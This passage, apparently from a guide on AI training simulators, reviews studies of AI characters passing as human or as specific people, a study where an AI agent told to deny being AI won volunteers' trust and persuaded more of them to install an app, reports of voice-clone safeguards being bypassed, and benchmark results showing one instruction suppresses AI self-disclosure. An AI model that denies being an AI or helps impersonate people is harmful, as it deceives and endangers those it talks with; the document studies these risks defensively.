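Those studies used general chatbots playing ordinary people. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2026) tested training characters by showing 50 psychology students 20 excerpts from medical interviews, half with a patient played by GPT-4o and half with a human patient. Without help, the students identified the AI patient only 32% of the time.

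That result overstates the AI's success, because the students were inclined to call everything human. They gave that answer for 68% of the AI excerpts and 78% of the human ones, so the ten-point gap is the better measure of their ability to tell the two apart. Another group received a short hint that computers tend to be more formal, avoid "um" and "ah", and write slightly longer answers. That group judged 48% of the AI excerpts and 85% of the human ones to be human, a gap of 36 points.

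A few sentences of advice therefore helped a lot, at least with this model. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares more recent models with human simulated patients and finds that the models still use too few fillers and hesitations and express more negative emotion, but it does not test whether readers notice these differences. Both comparisons are limited as evidence about real patients, because the humans in them were playing a part. In the students' excerpts, they were resident doctors. The students also could not ask their own questions.

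A Turing test judge knows that one of the two partners is a machine and is trying to identify it, while Denise's audience, the members of a support group, are not looking for one. That should make deception easier outside the laboratory, but a group also has many readers and may talk for months, which could make it harder. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) comes a little closer to this setting, with 17 people and 19 models in mixed discussions where everyone also acted as a judge. Some models still passed as human, but the discussions were short and everyone knew that the task was to identify machines.

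### Passing as a particular person

To imitate Denise's real counterpart, a character must convince people who know her. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called the Personal Imitation Game. A judge chats by text with two players who both claim to be the same friend. One is the friend, and the other is an impersonator who also knows the friend. They have up to ten minutes to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper.

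When all the players were human, judges identified their friend in 17 of 30 rounds. This is not distinguishable from guessing (p = 0.58), so typed conversation seems to be poor proof of identity even among friends. The rules made identification harder by banning personal questions unrelated to the topic, which a worried sister would ask.

The lead author then built an AI imitation of himself. It drew on 434,085 messages from ten years of his conversations, a 120-item personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, the software retrieved 50 relevant passages from the messages and put them into a prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model now several generations old. The team did not train the model on his data.

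Twenty of the author's friends, who had known him for an average of six and a half years, played without knowing that an AI was involved. In ten rounds the AI competed against another friend pretending to be him, and the judge picked the AI in seven. In 20 further rounds it competed against the author, and the judge picked the author in 13.

#### What seven wins out of ten can show

Seven wins out of ten looks as if the AI imitates the author better than his friends do. To test this, suppose that it does not, and that judges choose between the AI and the friend as if by tossing a coin. Ten tosses can fall in 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 1,024 equally likely ways. The number of ways to get each result at least as good as seven wins is:

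- 7 wins: 120 ways
- 8 wins: 45 ways
- 9 wins: 10 ways
- 10 wins: 1 way

That makes 176 ways out of 1,024, a probability of 0.17. Seven or more wins for the friend would have been just as noteworthy, so the usual two-sided test doubles the figure to 352/1,024, or 0.34. A coin would produce a result at least this lopsided in about one study in three.

The AI would have needed nine wins in ten rounds (p = 0.02) to meet the conventional threshold of 0.05, since eight wins give p = 0.11. The study also had little chance of detecting a real advantage. If judges truly preferred the AI 70% of the time, it would win nine or more of ten rounds only about 15% of the time. Winning 21 of 30 rounds, which is also 70%, would give p = 0.04.

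But a result that could be due to chance does not show that the AI and the friend are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's true win rate runs from 40% to 89%, so the AI could be somewhat worse than a friend or much better. The rounds against the author are also inconclusive (p = 0.26). The AI won 35% of them, with an interval of 18% to 57%, which is consistent with both a poor imitation and an indistinguishable one. Wellyanto and colleagues state this limitation clearly and present the game itself as their main contribution.

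#### What gave the imitation away

The interviews after the games are more useful to an assessor than the win rates. Of the 20 friends, 14 reported no suspicion when asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI. Those who doubted the imitation often thought it overdid the author's habits. It used too many emojis, and it used one of his favourite phrases much earlier in a conversation than he would. When a judge called it incompetent, it did not push back as the real author would have. It also ignored a mention of New Orleans, where the author and that judge had been to a bachelor party.

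Few operators would have this much material. The author handed over ten years of his own messages and described himself in writing, whereas a training simulator might hold an hour of a nurse's recorded conversations. Those recordings may capture how the nurse talks to patients but not what the nurse's friends know. Wellyanto and colleagues cite another study in which imitations failed to convince acquaintances but did far better with strangers. An imitation built from training recordings would therefore probably deceive the nurse's patients, or staff in another department of the hospital, more easily than the nurse's family.

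### Winning trust and getting someone to act

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which the scammer builds a close relationship over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. They told volunteers that the study was about online relationships. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. Both partners seemed to be people, but one was an AI agent instructed to deny being an AI. Of the 32 volunteers who started, 22 finished the week.

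The AI partner had a backstory and supporting software that summarized each day's conversation so the agent would remember it, delayed its replies, and restarted the conversation after a long silence unless the volunteer had signed off. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. The AI and human partners both followed a plan for the week that the researchers had adapted from real scammers' playbooks, and the conversations stayed platonic.

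On the final questionnaires, volunteers gave the AI significantly higher overall trust scores (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection, but was not significant for reliability (p = 0.076). One volunteer called the AI "a very good listener". Small failures did not undermine this trust. When the AI forgot a volunteer's name, for example, it was enough for it to apologize for being forgetful.

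On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten people (46%) and the human persuaded four (18%).

#### How far 22 people can take this

The trust result is reasonably solid for these partners, because each volunteer rated both and so served as their own comparison. It is less clear that it applies to other human partners. The human partners in the study were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced fraudsters, as Gressel and colleagues acknowledge. Because they chatted as part of their job, they may also have become bored and put in less effort, which would not happen with software. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, so some of the extra trust may have come from extra attention.

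The compliance result is weaker. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but give no p-value. Since everyone had both partners, a proper test depends on how many people installed only one partner's app, which can't be worked out from the published percentages. Four people installed the human's app and ten installed the AI's. If the four were all among the ten, six people installed only the AI's app and nobody installed only the human's, and an exact test gives p = 0.03. If the two groups did not overlap, it gives p = 0.18. The human also recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, so some volunteers may just have wanted the tool.

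The study gives fair evidence that a well-built agent can win a stranger's trust over a week, and suggestive evidence that people will then do it a small favour. Its results cannot be used to predict how many would hand over savings. Participants also had to chat every day, so they could not stop replying, as most targets of a real scam would.

A scam operator may not need the character to extract the money itself, though. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds, many of them trafficking victims. In one operation of about 300 people, low-level staff made up 87% of the workforce and handled first contact and trust-building. Senior staff then took over to extract the money. A character that can only win trust could be used in the trust-building stage. None of the insiders reported a fully automated scam, and some explained that coerced labour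 was still cheaper than paying for the models.

### Voices

Hearing a short recording of a voice does not seem to help people much in telling AI from humans. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people in the United States 16 clips, each 10 to 15 seconds long, from the opening of imagined scam calls. Half used commercial synthetic voices and half used two men reading the same scripts. Listeners identified the source correctly 37.5% of the time, which Bhatti and colleagues describe as significantly worse than chance.

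That description is misleading. Listeners could answer "AI", "human" or "unsure", and the researchers counted "unsure" as wrong. Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time, so 50% is too high a benchmark. The study also measured d′, which shows how well listeners distinguish the two kinds of voice regardless of any bias towards one answer. It was about zero, which suggests that these listeners could not tell the voices apart.

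Listeners' most common answer was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones. Many took pauses and filler words as proof that a speaker was human, but the researchers had written the same "uh" and "um" into every script, which may also have made the human readers sound stilted. Because the synthetic voices were generic, the study provides no evidence on whether a cloned voice would fool somebody who knows the speaker.

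Live conversation has been much harder for machines. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking with nine speech systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for 20 to 60 seconds each. The 397 people who listened to the recordings made 2,968 judgements. They took the systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, and recognised real humans as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

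The systems failed even though Li and colleagues discarded conversations in which a system revealed that it was an AI and evened out the pauses between speakers. What the systems said was close to human standard, but they spoke with too regular a rhythm, rarely hesitated, and expressed emotion unconvincingly. Scripts read out in advance by a speech generator did better than most of the live systems.

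An assessor should therefore give separate ratings to voices that leave messages and voices that hold conversations. Li and colleagues collected their judgements by September 2025, and speech systems have improved since, so the gap may have narrowed. A simulator's owner could cheaply repeat the test with the simulator's voice.

### Live video

A moving face currently seems to reveal that a character is AI more often than it helps the character pass as human. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026), 200 paid participants each had a video call with an AI agent. Nobody told them beforehand that they would meet one, and the agents had instructions to present themselves as human. The agents combined faces from two commercial suppliers, Tavus and HeyGen, with various voices and language models.

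After the call, 80.5% of participants reported that they had realized within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI, and 1% that they had not realized at all. The cues they mentioned most often were unnatural movement, the voice and facial expressions. The agents also took an average of 3.8 seconds to reply, compared with about a quarter of a second for people talking face to face in English. Participants found the conversation more realistic than the picture.

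The 80.5% is probably too high, because the researchers asked participants how long it took them to realize that they were talking to an AI, which revealed that their partner was one. The romance-scam study shows that such a disclosure can matter a lot. Volunteers there had trusted their AI partner for a week, but 20 of the 22 correctly identified it once told that one partner was artificial. Asking the video participants an open question about their partner first would have been more informative. Still, even after a large correction, most of them would have noticed quickly, and the agents' slow replies are documented.

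#### How well software identifies AI agents

Barrington and colleagues also ran existing detectors on the recordings and report their equal error rates. The equal error rate is a detector's error rate when its strictness is set so that the share of AI agents it misses equals the share of humans it wrongly flags. Random guessing would score 50%.

| What the detector examined | Best result, HeyGen agents | Same detector, Tavus agents |
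|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 8% | 23% |
| Voice | 23% | 26% |
| Face | 33% | 72% |

The transcript detector did best, even though people had relied mainly on what they saw and heard. But its error rate nearly tripled with a different supplier's agents, and the two other transcript detectors were no better than chance. The face detector did worse than chance on the Tavus agents. Li and colleagues similarly found that nine general-purpose AI models could not reliably tell human speakers from machines, although a judge they trained for the purpose could.

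Even 8% is a high error rate where AI agents are rare. If one caller in a hundred to a clinic were an AI agent, then among 10,000 callers the detector would catch 92 of the 100 agents but also flag 792 of the 9,900 humans. Only about one flagged caller in ten would be an AI agent. A clinic could use such a flag as a reason to ask another question, but not as a reason to hang up on a patient.

### Rating a simulator's features

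The table applies these findings to the parts of a simulator. Its ratings describe how good the evidence is, not how dangerous each part is. A cloned voice, for example, has no rating because none of these studies tested one.

| Feature | Question it bears on | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Character sheet | Can it pass as some human in text? | Strong. Jones and Bergen found a large effect of the persona in repeated experiments, but in Finland the model wrote its own. |
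| Messages and personal facts about a real individual | Can it pass as that person? | Weak. Wellyanto and colleagues imitated one man, and no win rate differed from chance. |
| Memory between sessions and unprompted check-ins | Can it win trust? | Moderate for the whole agent, from 22 people over a week. Gressel and colleagues did not test these parts separately. |
| A persuasive goal in the scenario | Can it get someone to act? | Weak. Ten people against four agreed to a harmless request. |
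| Synthetic voice, recorded | Can it pass as some human? | Moderate. Listeners could not tell, but there were only 22 of them and 16 short clips. |
| Synthetic voice, live | Can it pass as some human? | Strong that the systems of 2025 did not. Newer ones need a new test. |
| Cloned voice | Can it pass as that person? | Untested in these studies. |
| Live face | Can it pass as some human? | Moderate that it usually does not, from 200 calls with leading questions afterwards. |
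| Scores from training sessions | Can they make a character better at getting people to act? | Untested in these studies. |

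## Deciding whose face, voice and words a character may copy

The writer of a character can invent somebody, combine several real people, hire an actor, copy a colleague who agrees, or copy a named person who has not agreed. Each option generally gives an impersonator more to work with than the one before it, so a sensible rule is to choose the first that meets the learning aim. None of the trials described earlier tested whether learners gain more from a copy of a real person, so any reason for choosing a later option has to come from the course itself.

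### How much of a real person a course needs

An invented person is enough for most courses. Course authors can change the character's age, history or temper to suit the lesson without being unfair to a real person. An invented character can still deceive strangers, but it doesn't impersonate anyone unless it resembles a real person by accident. Authors can reduce that risk by checking the character's name and job against lists of staff and patients, and by running a reverse image search on an AI-generated face.

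A composite character gives learners details that an author might not think of, such as how many pillows a patient with heart failure sleeps on. But it may hide some contributors less well than others. If the character's rare disease, unusual job and family quarrel all come from the same patient, the character depicts that patient under another name. Authors can record where each detail came from and change any that would identify a contributor.

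Learners complain that AI patients sound mechanical. A hired actor can record convincing grief or irritation as source material for the character's voice. The actor also has a contract, although contracts did not keep the faces of Synthesia's actors out of propaganda.

If a colleague consents to being copied, trainees can practise with a familiar character. A junior doctor can rehearse a night-time phone call to the consultant (a senior hospital specialist) who will answer the real one. But nurses and pharmacists throughout the hospital are used to acting on the consultant's voice, so a leaked copy would be far more useful to an impersonator than a leaked copy of an unknown actor's voice.

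Copying a specific person from outside the organization can prepare learners to meet them. For example, detectives might want to practise on a copy of the man they will interview tomorrow. He hasn't agreed to this and probably doesn't know about it. The copy may also be inaccurate, which would prepare the detectives for the wrong behaviour. They could get most of the benefit from an invented suspect who interrupts and distrusts the police in the same way.

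### What consent has to cover

*AI human avatars* (2025), a University of Reading briefing, describes an avatar as reproducing a person's appearance, voice and mannerisms without their direct physical participation. An actor in an ordinary training film at least knows what they said on the day. Somebody who lends a voice to a live character agrees to sentences that nobody has written yet, so the agreement has to set limits on them in advance. It should settle at least these points:

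- Uses: which course, which learners, what the character may talk about, and what it must never do, such as contact a real patient. Synthesia's *Acceptable Use Policy* treats one use separately, since customers may put a custom avatar in paid social media advertising only with appropriate consent from the person.
- Duration: an end date, plus any event that ends permission early, such as leaving the job.
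- Languages: Synthesia offers more than 160, and few people could check what their avatar was saying in most of them.
- Resale: whether the supplier may offer the character to other customers, or pass it on if somebody buys the company.
- Withdrawal: whom to tell, how quickly the character stops, and what happens to the original sample, the voice model and existing recordings.

The agreement should also cover the person's words. A colleague may be happy to let a character use their voice but still object to a character sheet that copies their catchphrases and bad temper.

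### What Runway and other suppliers allow

Copying a person now takes very little material. A reporter for GZERO Media (2024) made a home version of a Synthesia avatar in July 2024 with ten minutes of filming. Runway, an AI video company, launched a service in March 2026 that builds a live conversational character from a single image.

McDowell (2026) reports in *Building Interactive AI Characters Responsibly* that, at launch, Runway did not permit avatars featuring children, public figures or content protected by intellectual property law without authorization. It also limited medical, legal and financial advice, and uses that mimic professional therapy or counselling. A simulated patient would probably be acceptable, because the learner gives the advice, but a simulated consultant who tells a trainee what to prescribe might not be.

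The launch post is vaguer about private people. McDowell gives support avatars modelled on consenting employees as an example of legitimate use. He asks what verification should be required before someone copies a real person, but doesn't announce any. Runway provides a way to report an unauthorized copy, which helps only people who know the copy exists.

Synthesia and HeyGen, another avatar company, are more explicit. Synthesia's *Photo Avatars Content Moderation* requires a photo and a consent video of the same person. HeyGen's *Content Moderation Policy* (2024) requires explicit consent, and customers must keep verifiable evidence of permission for a cloned voice. The same rules cover a voice designed to resemble an identifiable person. When permission expires or the speaker withdraws it, customers must stop generating and sharing the affected material.

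| Person to copy | Runway, from McDowell | Synthesia photo avatars | HeyGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consenting colleague | Allowed | Allowed after a photo and live consent video | Allowed with explicit consent |
| Public figure | Not without authorization | Not allowed | Explicit consent; a voice also needs HeyGen's written approval |
| Dead person | Historical figures in education are an example of legitimate use | Not allowed | A voice needs authorization from whoever can legally give it, and HeyGen's written approval |

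HeyGen also prohibits avatars that appear to be under 18, even if they aren't based on a real person. A crisis-line trainer therefore could not create a face on HeyGen for a teenage character like Riley.

The voice company ElevenLabs has the strictest rule on who may make a copy. It does not let customers make a professional clone of someone else's voice, even with that person's consent (*Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?*). The speaker has to create and verify the clone in their own account and can then share it through a private link. This is more work for a simulator developer, but it keeps the original clone in the speaker's account. The rule is for professional clones, so a buyer should ask what applies to the company's quicker instant clones.

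### How platforms check consent, and how the checks fail

A platform has to establish that the person consenting is the person in the sample and is consenting now. The avatar company D-ID describes a fairly typical procedure in *What is the consent process for creating an Express Avatar*. D-ID does not accept uploads, so the person records a statement by webcam and reads out a passcode that changes. Software compares the transcript with the script, and the face and voice with those in the avatar footage. Synthesia also asks for a passcode, and it rejects videos that look replayed or staged, or in which the person seems confused or coerced.

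A voice-only check works similarly. ElevenLabs' older post *Create a perfect digital copy of your voice* describes giving the user ten seconds to read a prompt aloud, then comparing that recording with the uploaded audio. After five failures, the user had to request a manual check.

The software sometimes rejects the real owner of a voice or face. ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* recommends avoiding background noise and speaking in a similar style to the original samples. AI Studios' *Can I create a custom avatar of a celebrity* says that its celebrity block can catch an ordinary person who looks like a star. Support staff then decide whether to override the software, so their checks need to be as strict as the software's.

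Impostors can also get past voice-cloning safeguards. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* found that the company's ban on cloning politicians running for office was easy to circumvent. Even an effective block on famous voices would not protect a ward sister, because her voice would not be on the list. A changing spoken passcode prevents the replay of an old recording, but it is weaker against software that can produce new speech in the same voice. HeyGen acknowledges that its automated checks "do not establish that every voice or use has been verified or authorized".

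Even a consent check that works perfectly may not show that a person freely agreed to each use of their likeness. Synthesia's consent statement must show that the person knows their likeness will become an avatar that can generate videos, but it need not specify which videos. An employee who looks relaxed on camera may still have felt unable to refuse a manager. D-ID saves a consent recording to the account for use with later avatars, so an employer that controls the account might make a second avatar without asking the employee again.

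These checks also compare only faces and voices, so a character sheet that copies a consultant's favourite insults would pass all of them if it were read in a stock voice. Only the people who commission and review the sheet can notice the copying.

### Learners' recordings and patients' records

A simulator can also collect what someone would need to impersonate a learner, even if nobody intended to copy anyone. ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* recommends one to two minutes of clean audio of a single speaker for an instant clone, which a simulator may well have if it stores the learner's side on a separate track. A single frame of video may be enough to animate the learner's face. Transcripts record how a nurse introduces herself or calms an angry relative, which could help a copy of her convince patients who have met her a few times.

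A case record with the patient's name removed can still contain an unusual combination of illness, occupation and family history, and somebody who knows those details could use them to pass as the patient at a clinic. Simulated patients are meant to answer learners' questions, so a character that follows one record closely also discloses it to any learner who asks good questions. Authors can change the identifying facts that are irrelevant to the diagnosis, or combine records and check the composite as described above.

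Deleting recordings sooner reduces how many somebody can take at once, though it doesn't remove copies already made. A school that records 100 sessions a week and deletes them after four weeks holds about 400 at any time. If it keeps them for three years, it holds about 15,600. Scoring is rarely a reason to delay deletion, since MedSimAI's reports arrive within minutes, but a teacher may need the audio for the debrief, and a learner may need it to challenge a score. After that, a transcript without the learner's name is usually enough.

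Limits on reuse keep a student's recording from reaching people the student didn't expect to have it. A student who agrees to be recorded for feedback has not agreed to let the supplier use the recording to tune a commercial voice. That use needs a separate request, which the student can refuse without losing a place on the course. Unless the contract allows an inspection, the school will mostly have to trust the supplier to respect the student's answer.

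Restricting access mainly prevents casual copying. If tutors can play a session but not download it, fewer copies end up on laptops, although anyone who can hear a recording can still re-record it. The same restrictions should cover any samples and consent videos the simulator's owner keeps, because these may be cleaner recordings than the sessions.

### Digital replica law in late 2026

Digital replica laws cover realistic AI copies of identifiable people. They differ considerably between countries, and two of the best-known proposals were not yet in force in late 2026.

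The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would give everyone a right to authorize digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. A licence from a living adult would have to be written and signed, describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity, and last no more than ten years. The bill exempts accredited nonprofit educational institutions acting without commercial advantage, which might cover a medical school but not the company that sells it a simulator.

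The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously, as the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn announced in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). But Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

Americans therefore still depend largely on state law. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, extended an existing right over a person's likeness to cover unauthorized commercial use of their voice, as Morrison Foerster's *Digital Avatars Deep Dive Series* explains. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images published without consent, so it would not help a consultant whose voice somebody had copied.

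Denmark's draft law would make it illegal to publish realistic imitations of someone's appearance or voice without consent, with exceptions for satire and social criticism, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). The draft was expected to take effect on July 1, 2026, but Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reported the bill's introduction only in October. The culture minister then hoped it could take effect at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). By December, Olson's *Denmark’s unique deepfake law* (2026) was already referring to a "new deepfake regime", so anyone running a simulator in Denmark should check the bill's final text and starting date.

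Other EU countries had already acted. Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* reports that Cyprus adopted a right against deepfakes of a person's physical characteristics in March 2026. France makes it an offence to disseminate AI-generated content showing a person's image or words without consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or labelled. That offence would probably not cover an openly artificial character in a classroom, but it could cover the same copy if somebody passed it off as real. Italy also has criminal provisions on unlawful dissemination.

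Dennemeyer's *A new sense of self* adds that EU data protection law can apply to a replica clear enough to identify someone, and that hosting services must let people report content they consider illegal. The EU's labelling duties for AI content are separate from these rules.

According to the IP Helpdesk, China requires providers to label synthetic content, while South Korea has focused on sexual deepfakes and elections. Japanese authorities have begun to examine civil liability for unauthorized AI use of a person's voice or likeness.

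Many of these rules apply when somebody publishes or distributes a copy, so they may offer little protection against one that stays inside a closed course. Bukingolts argues that copying is not justified just because no rule prohibits it. A simulator's owner will often have to decide without clear legal guidance.

### A consultant who leaves

Suppose a public hospital wants junior doctors to practise phoning a senior colleague about a patient who is getting worse. It proposes to copy Anita Rowe, a hypothetical cardiologist known for being brisk when phoned at night. The doctors need to learn how to get help from someone impatient, and they could practise that with an invented consultant voiced by an actor. The only reason to copy Rowe is that these doctors will have to phone her in their actual work, and that reason applies only while she works at the hospital.

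If the hospital still wants her, someone other than her manager should ask, and the permission should not be part of her employment contract. A suitable agreement would cover live audio in English for this course only, for twelve months or until she leaves, whichever comes first. It would rule out resale, model training and any message to real staff or patients. She would also read the character sheet, because the hospital describes her temper in it.

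With ElevenLabs' professional clone, Rowe would make the copy in her own account and share it with the hospital, after confirming that she can stop sharing it later. The hospital may also need permission from ElevenLabs, whose *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) requires prior written approval for government-owned or government-controlled organizations that perform public functions, and for anyone supplying the service to them. If the hospital chose a Synthesia avatar instead, Synthesia's *Privacy Policy* would treat the material behind it as customer data, so Rowe might have to ask her former employer to delete that material.

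Eighteen months later, after one renewal, Rowe takes a job elsewhere. On her last day, the hospital switches off the character and deletes the samples of her voice and any copies of the voice model. It also has to deal with the learners' session recordings, which contain Rowe's synthetic voice alongside their own. Someone outside the project then tries to start the character to check that it no longer works, and the hospital confirms the deletion to Rowe in writing.

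Without an end date, the position would be much less clear. Under the NO FAKES bill, the hospital could keep using an authorized recording after the licence expired, on the same terms. A live character would probably need a current licence, because it produces new speech in every call. Nurses who remember Rowe might still act on a call in her voice, and she might not hear about it once she had left the hospital.

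The course can continue with a new voice and name, but the hospital must also rewrite the character sheet. Otherwise, the new consultant will still use Rowe's turns of phrase, and Rowe's former colleagues will recognise her.

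## Making sure people know they are talking to a simulation

Even with Rowe's consent, a nurse who answers the phone could mistake the character for Rowe. The nurse needs to know that the voice is artificial, and so does anyone else who might mistake a character for a person.

Reminders that a character is simulated can get in the way of training. A crisis-line volunteer will learn little if the frightened teenager in the simulation keeps saying it is a language model. But when someone sincerely asks whether they are talking to an AI, a character that stays in role deceives them about something that may affect what they say next.

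### When a character should leave its role

*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) deals with this conflict by separating a system's role from its identity. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. For them, "Are you a maths tutor?" is about the role, and a system playing a tutor may answer yes. "Are you a human?" is about identity, and they want the system to answer it explicitly and truthfully every time. The system need not raise the subject unless asked, so people who want an uninterrupted role-play can have one.

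This rule suits most simulators. Doctors ask patients about pain, work and family but hardly ever whether they are human, and a truthful answer would interrupt the exercise for only about one line. Denise Hallam, the invented cancer patient, could reply "I'm an AI playing a patient. Shall we carry on?" and then resume playing a frightened patient. In a call-centre course, a simulated angry customer might demand to know whether the trainee is a bot, but there the character is asking the question, and the trainee can truthfully say no.

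Indirect questions are harder to handle. A student who asks Denise whether she is married is taking a social history, and she should answer in role. A suspicious member of the cancer support group might ask a copy of Denise the same question to check whether she is real. Nobody could tell from the wording which of the two is asking, so a rule about direct questions would not protect that member.

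### Why a notice at enrolment is not enough

A school can notify every student at enrolment that the patients on the course are software. The notice works if students remember it and its wording is clear. "Virtual patient", for example, is not very clear at a school that also hires actors to play patients over video calls.

But the notice is in the school's enrolment system. Somebody who copies Denise's character sheet and voice does not copy the notice, and the members of the support group never enrolled, so they would not have seen it. The school could write a disclosure rule into the character sheet. Anyone who copied the sheet would then copy the rule too, but they could delete it.

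### How people ask, and how models answer

*REALITYTEST* (2026), a UK AI Security Institute benchmark for comparing models, provides the best evidence on whether they tell the truth when asked.

Its developers first looked for situations in which people are unsure what they are talking to. Of the 503 people they surveyed in the United Kingdom, 62.6% had been unsure at some point, mostly when dealing with customer service. Fraud rarely came up in the survey, so they also read 50 Reddit threads containing 1,957 comments. They used the survey and the threads to write scenarios, including a banking chat, a dating conversation and an AI companion.

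They then showed scenarios to 784 people from 49 countries and asked each person what they would say next to find out whether the other party was an AI. The participants typed or spoke 3,152 queries in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi or French.

| What people did | Share of queries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 30.9% | "Are you human or an AI chatbot?" |
| Asked about the other party's life or role | 18.0% | "Are you married?" |
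| Asked for something a machine might not manage | 10.7% | "Can we video call?" |
| Tried a known weakness of AI systems | 3.2% | A sudden demand for a pancake recipe |
| Did not probe explicitly | 37.3% | Checking the story another way, or leaving the conversation |

Direct questions are probably rarer in ordinary life than the 31% suggests, because these participants were told to find out, and people who never suspect an AI will not ask. The figure for people who did not probe is also a little too high, since some of them misunderstood the task. Direct questions were less common in the dating scenarios, probably because they could offend a real match. A member of a cancer support group might feel the same reluctance.

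#### The range across models

The developers gave 17 text models and six speech models a role, with no instruction about disclosure, and then asked them the direct questions. A language model graded the answers and counted only a clear statement of being an AI as disclosure. A low score can therefore reflect evasive answers as well as outright claims to be human.

Text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and speech models between 10% and 57%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate. GPT-5.1 disclosed 86% of the time, but GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did so only 13% of the time. Google's models had some of the lowest rates in both text and speech.

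The wording of the question affected disclosure more than the choice of model did, accounting for 26% of the variation in text and 37% in speech, compared with 18% and 10% for the model. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed less than half the time in response to some questions. A developer who types "Are you an AI?" a few times and gets honest answers therefore has little evidence that the model will disclose when the question is worded differently.

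#### What instructions do to the best models

The developers next varied the instructions given to the three best text models and the three best speech models. With no role to play, the models disclosed that they were AI in 75% to 91% of conversations. Giving them a role reduced this to between 52% and 78%, and telling them to stay in character reduced it further. With a one-sentence instruction not to disclose, the range was 3% to 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from nearly 90% without a role to below 5% with that instruction. Adding up to 20 turns of earlier conversation raised disclosure in some scenarios and lowered it in others.

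These results also matter for developers who don't mean to hide anything. An ordinary character sheet gives the model a role and often tells it to stay in character, which makes it less likely to disclose that it is an AI.

It is sensible to add a line to the character sheet requiring the character to disclose that it is a simulation, but this may not be enough. When Gausen and colleagues combined a disclosure requirement with an instruction to conceal, disclosure stayed below 25%. A school's character sheet would not contain the opposing instruction, so the line might work much better there, but the school should test it.

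It should also test speech separately. Gausen and colleagues found that GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text, but the four models *REALITYTEST* tested in both disclosed slightly less often in speech. The two studies used different questions, and the benchmark's spoken questions also differed from its typed ones.

None of the scenarios involved a training simulator, and the developers drew all of them from English-language reports. But the typed questions and the code are public, and researchers can apply for the recordings. A simulator's owner can therefore test a character with several hundred real questions before learners meet it, and again whenever the supplier changes the model.

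### What each measure survives

A notice can appear on the screen, in the audio or in the model's own answers, and its placement determines how somebody could lose or remove it. Only the percentages in the table below are measurements, and they come from *REALITYTEST*. The other entries follow from how each measure works.

| Measure | If somebody copies the character to another system | If somebody records the screen or call | If somebody changes the prompt |
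|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Lost with the original screen | Survives unless cropped out | Survives if the software draws it |
| Spoken notice at the start | Lost, unless the character sheet includes it | Survives in a full recording but not in a later clip | Survives if the software plays it, but not reliably if the model must say it |
| Pause command that ends the role | Lost if the simulator's software handles it | Useless, because a recording can't respond | Survives if the software handles it |
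| Watermark (a hidden signal in the output) | Survives only if the new system also adds one | May survive, but compression can damage it | Survives if the generator adds it automatically |
| Disclosure rule trained into the base model | Survives only if the new system uses that model | Useless for a viewer's own questions | Weak: 3% to 27% disclosure after one opposing sentence |

Visible labels are easy to add, but people stop noticing them. The labels that Gausen and colleagues found on Claude and Character.AI in January 2026 were in small print. Visible labels also don't work on phone calls, which are audio only.

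A pause command works better in a classroom than in the wider world. Gausen and colleagues considered a universal safe word that would make any AI identify itself, but decided against it because many people wouldn't know the word, slight variations might fail, and attackers would know which response to train away. A school can teach its students the command, which mostly solves the first problem. A button is better because the software can stop the character and display a notice even if the model fails to follow the command, but neither method helps someone outside the school who encounters a copy of the character.

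Watermarks are more useful to an investigator than to a nurse on the phone, because software has to detect them, and detecting them reliably during a live call is still an unsolved problem.

In principle, a rule in the base model is the most attractive way to protect strangers, because it would apply in any product built on that model. Gausen and colleagues argue for training models to treat disclosure as fixed while leaving style and expertise open to change. They also suggest a filter that recognizes questions about identity and supplies the true answer. Current models fall far short of this standard, and someone with a downloadable model could try to train the rule out.

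A simulator can give its own learners a label drawn by the software, a pause button and a tested disclosure line, but none of these reliably protects people who encounter a stolen character.

### Duties in the European Union

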